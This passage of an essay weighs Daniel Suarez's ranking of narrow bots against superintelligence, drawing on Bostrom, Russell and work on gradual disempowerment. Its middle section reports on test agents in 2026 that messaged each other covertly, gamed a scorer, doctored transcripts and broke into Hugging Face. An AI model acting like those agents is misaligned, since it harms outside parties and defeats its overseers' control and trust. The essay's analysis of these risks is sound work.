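The last item on the list is "a few tame bots" to help people form a symbiotic relationship with narrow AI. The summariser does not define "tame", but the nearest everyday example is probably a spam filter, which protects its user from other bots. Whether it is tame depends on who can change its rules. A filter run by an email company may block fraud but let through the company's own advertisements, and the user would find this hard to detect.

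### Local networks and local models

By 2015 Suarez had shifted his emphasis from proving who was human to who controlled the network. He told Kuhr that large telecoms companies' physical control of the internet's cables had weakened even Tor, which hides people's traffic by relaying it through other computers. He thought the internet had made total surveillance cheap, and quoted a former member of the Stasi, the East German secret police, who said such a system would have been "a dream come true". He proposed building local mesh networks, in which devices pass messages directly to nearby devices rather than through a central company.

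A mesh network needs no register of humans, so no gatekeeper decides who can join, but bots can join too. It would make mass surveillance more expensive, because a spy would have to listen in thousands of places instead of one. It would do little about social media platforms, since people could still reach them through the mesh. Suarez told Kuhr that it would "fall to us to establish checks and balances" on platforms, because users have no inalienable rights there and companies alone decide what to do with users' data. He did not say what the checks should be. He expected some people to pay extra for privacy and thought it sad that they would have to.

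Suarez had already made a wider case for local control to Time, saying that regions should be more self-reliant and that society needed "a little bit of inefficiency". Different regions would solve problems in different ways, so one failure would not bring everything down, and people would not have to answer to a distant power. But if firms adopt bots to save money, as his argument assumes, few will choose to be inefficient unless a law or their customers make them.

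The same concern appears in his interview with Leo Laporte on 12 November 2026. TWiT's *Daniel Suarez* (2026) lists local AI models and the risks of concentrating power in a few centralised technologies among its subjects. A local model runs on the user's own computer instead of in a company's data centre, so the company cannot read the conversation, raise the price or cut the user off. That makes it a better candidate for a tame bot than anything available in 2008. But its user still cannot read its rules, because its developer determined most of its behavior in training and even experts can only partly explain how it works.

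Local control also makes an orphaned program harder to stop. Knight could shut down Power Peg because it owned all eight servers. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own data centre, but it cannot recall copies already on users' laptops. Suarez wanted a society with no single points of failure, but he designed the Daemon the same way, which makes it hard to shut down.

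## Why Suarez ranks narrow bots above a conscious superintelligence

Suarez ranked ordinary bots above the thinking machines in films because the dangers he feared, despotism and orphaned programs, required only the software of 2008. According to the summary of his talk, readers should forget about robots like HAL arriving "a few decades from now" because "the takeover is already underway".

Suarez ranks narrow bots as a greater danger than a conscious superintelligence because bots already exist and institutions already act on what they produce. He argues that a program can do harm without being conscious, as a parasite can without a brain. People could therefore lose control to such programs before any machine becomes conscious, and anyone waiting for a conscious machine would miss the danger.

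Stray's account is the best check on whether Suarez argued that narrow bots are a greater danger than a conscious superintelligence. It appeared ten days before the Long Now post that carried the summary, so Stray is unlikely to have copied the summary. In his account, people can lose control "well before the appearance of consciousness on the internet".

The two accounts differ on how to treat the old fears about machines. The summariser drops HAL, so a reader can stop worrying about superintelligence. In Stray's account, Suarez asks people to take all the usual machine doomsday scenarios seriously, because they are "entirely possible" without a conscious machine like HAL politely refusing an order. Stray's version is the better argument, though he may have supplied some of it himself, since a viewer who commented on Soob complained that Suarez "skimmed major sections" and never tied his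 ideas together.

### The interview of November 2026

Suarez returned to the comparison eighteen years later on the weekly podcast *Intelligent Machines*, hosted by Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis and Paris Martineau, in the 18 November episode (TWiT, *I Like Money Bro*, 2026). The next day, TWiT published an article about the conversation, *What Makes Human Intelligence Unique in the Age of AI?* (2026). The article is labeled "AI-generated, human-reviewed" and does not quote a full sentence from Suarez. Its readers therefore get his views through a program, which is itself an example of bot-mediated reality.

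According to the article, Suarez thinks AI is not conscious, "at least for now". Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, have no "internal sensorium" and no awareness of reality outside text. They can imitate intelligent conversation but don't understand it. They work best in narrow, well-defined domains, for example when helping lawyers and insurers with large data sets, and expecting general creativity or common sense from them is unrealistic. Suarez also doubts that they could redesign themselves without outside help.

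The remark about marketing is less clearly his, since TWiT reports that Suarez "along with the hosts" regards bold predictions of a rapid AI takeover as more "marketing hype" than imminent reality. The bluntest sentence, that fears of uncontrollable AI "are not supported by current technical reality", appears unattributed in a list of takeaways. The article also credits Suarez and the hosts with a worry that fits his older argument much better, that people may lose skills they hand to software, as drivers with GPS have become worse at reading maps.

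If Stray reported the 2008 talk correctly, Suarez's new position needs an extra premise, that language models aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Their lack of consciousness doesn't make a catastrophe less likely if the catastrophe doesn't require consciousness. His argument therefore depends on his doubts about narrow domains, creativity and self-improvement.

### Competence without consciousness

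The people best known for warning about superintelligence don't think it has to be conscious either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system's intelligence and its goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Most goals would also give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve them otherwise. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Russell adds that if experts could tell from a program's code that it would destroy humanity, learning that it was also conscious would not change their prediction.

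HAL is therefore a poor example of what Bostrom and Russell fear. A machine could be far more capable than any person and feel nothing, and Suarez's three claims give no reason to consider that machine less dangerous than a credit score. His own fiction suggests otherwise, since the Daemon feels nothing yet pursues Sobol's goals against resistance. With better judgment and fewer mistakes, it would be quite close to the machine Bostrom describes.

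The phrase about reality outside text may raise a more serious doubt if it refers to what a system can detect, which is a matter of competence and has little to do with feeling. A program that can't check its picture of the world will act on false information, as the Daemon does when someone plants a news story. But engineers can reduce this limit without making anything conscious. A model that can run a command and read the result has some contact with the world, even if only through text.

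### A nearer danger and a larger one

The ranking also depends on timing, but a danger isn't larger because it comes sooner. A lender with a faulty rule may wrongly refuse thousands of people, but it can correct the rule the next year, whereas nobody could reverse a superintelligence's permanent takeover. Suppose the takeover would be a thousand times as bad as the faulty rule and had a 1% chance of happening, while the faulty rule was certain. Weighted by probability, the takeover would still be ten times as serious. These numbers are invented, but they show why Suarez needs to estimate how large each danger is as well as when it will arrive.

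Suarez could argue that a near danger deserves attention first because there is less time to deal with it. That is often sensible, though a distant danger may take longer to prepare for. A better defence of his ranking is that the early danger contributes to the later one. Once banks and governments have connected their decisions to software and let go of the staff who made them, a more capable system can gain control through those connections without having to seize it. On this view, though, narrow automation is one route to the larger danger, so there is little point in ranking the two.

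The gap in time has also shrunk. In 2008 the summariser could put HAL decades away, but the news list for Suarez's own episode on TWiT included an OpenAI board member's worry that an AI "takeover" of society could be months away. AI companies can gain from appearing powerful, so the charge of hype is worth considering, but it is harder to apply to what outside investigators found at OpenAI that summer.

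### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with limited supervision. The test, ExploitGym, had each agent break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

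OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same store. Some tasks were impossible because agents could not break in using the specified weakness. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the names of folders in the store. Other agents found them, and about 1,200 eventually used the store as a message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer. But they had read the paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to make cheating look honest. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressed any agent whose budget was almost gone to run experiments that would probably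 ruin its own task, so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the break-in, and they could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, though early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

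As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around. An agent could have handed in a reverse-engineered flag on the first night and passed. Like the Daemon and the selling program in the flash crash, the agents acted on a picture of events that they could not verify. The agents were far more capable than either program, and their mistake led them to attack a real company.

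These agents fit neither of the categories Suarez compared. They were not narrow, because they read a research paper, invented a way to communicate, divided up the work and broke into an organisation that wasn't part of their task, all without anyone having written rules for it.

Nobody knows whether they were conscious, either. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) describes work by Cameron Berg, who runs a research group on the question. Berg gave AI models descriptions of various systems and had them score each one against the main theories of consciousness. The scores implied a probability of consciousness of roughly 30% for a leading language model, 40–45% for the same model set up as an agent, and about 46% for a bee. The method is shaky, since the scores went up when Berg told the models that the system was identical to themselves. Still, nobody can currently show that Suarez's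 flat "no" is right.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, mostly to help the shared research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, sees this as "a kind of selflessness" that makes such agents frightening opponents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their attempts to doctor transcripts were aimed at the automated scorer.

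Cotra took a much darker view. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had read the evidence, but her figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and by 13 July they still had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. The investigators also relied heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. But marketing doesn't explain Cotra's alarm well. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The incident also wasn't isolated, since The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies.

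Suarez can fairly reply that nobody needed to settle whether the agents were conscious to see that OpenAI had lost control of them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argues that every company should rethink how it secures its agents, advice that is equally sound whether or not an agent feels anything. The case also supports Stray's point about interactions better than the flash crash does, because the agents together reached results that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

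The reply doesn't justify the word "narrow". In 2008 Stray wrote of the harm that could come from "an enormous system of stupid but autonomous agents". The system at OpenAI was enormous and its agents were autonomous, but they weren't stupid. So the case supports what Suarez argued in 2008 about consciousness, but it counts against the 2026 view, reported by TWiT, that AI is safe to leave out of takeover stories because it is only good at limited tasks.

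### Creativity and self-improvement

TWiT's example of human creativity is the smartphone, which combined a phone and a computer. The article says current AI is not equipped to connect ideas in this way. Recent mathematics is strong evidence against the general claim that AI can't connect ideas. Many results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

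In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes another case, in which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

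Suarez might answer that mathematics is the sort of well-defined domain he had in mind, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. He would be right about checking, but that doesn't explain where the ideas came from, since human researchers could check their proofs too and had not found these results. His doubt is more defensible for products like the smartphone, because their success depends on what people turn out to want, and no program can verify that in advance.

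Suarez is literally right about self-improvement. A language model does not normally rewrite itself while it is running, and a company has to supply the computers and decide to train the next version. But the model can do part of the research that goes into its successor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The paper also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

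*TasteVal* covers designing and interpreting experiments, which is only part of AI research, so it does not describe a machine that improves itself without help. But Suarez never thought that was necessary, since the Daemon relied on its members to improve it. An AI company has its own reasons to improve its models, and it can now use those models to help. Needing people's help didn't stop the Daemon from growing more powerful, so it seems a poor reason to feel reassured about language models.

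### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI researchers have reached a worry much like Suarez's old one from the opposite starting point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes an argument much like the one about armies in Suarez's TED talk, but applies it to economies, governments and cultures. These institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run, and AI could end that dependence. Change in one institution also drives change in the others, for example when firms that have automated use their profits to influence the law.

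David Duvenaud, a co-author who teaches machine learning at the University of Toronto, argued on The Cognitive Revolution that people could lose control through many small, sensible decisions to hand things over to AI, even if each AI does roughly what its makers want. This worries him more than a rogue machine does. He compares humans to monkeys who trade bananas and assume that the human economy must ultimately answer to them. Stray's remark about "millions of tiny automated efficiencies", made seventeen years before the paper appeared, describes much the same process.

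The two arguments differ most over how capable the software has to be. Suarez's bots can take decisions away from people even while doing the job badly, as a credit scoring system may when it confuses two men with the same name. Gradual disempowerment depends on AI doing the job well. In Duvenaud's version, people become unemployable because employers will want a reliable machine for anything important, rather than a human who might have a stroke. If AI stopped improving now, Suarez's complaint about secret scoring formulas would still apply, but most of what Kulveit and colleagues predict would probably never happen.

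They also disagree about who ends up in charge. In the 2008 summary, a few people run humanity through their bots. Kulveit and colleagues say even those few could lose control, because an owner who makes decisions personally may fall behind rivals who leave them to AI. Suarez's remedies, such as a network for verified humans, are meant to let more people share control. Duvenaud thinks a stable world for humans might need much harsher limits, including bans on AI that improves itself and on AI that shapes culture.

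Suarez's doubts about language models create a problem for his argument. If AI is confined to narrow tasks, companies and governments will still need people for any work that takes general judgment, and those people can refuse, strike or leak information. The summariser's prediction that most people will be "unable to make decisions of any consequence" is much easier to believe if Suarez is wrong about the limits of AI.
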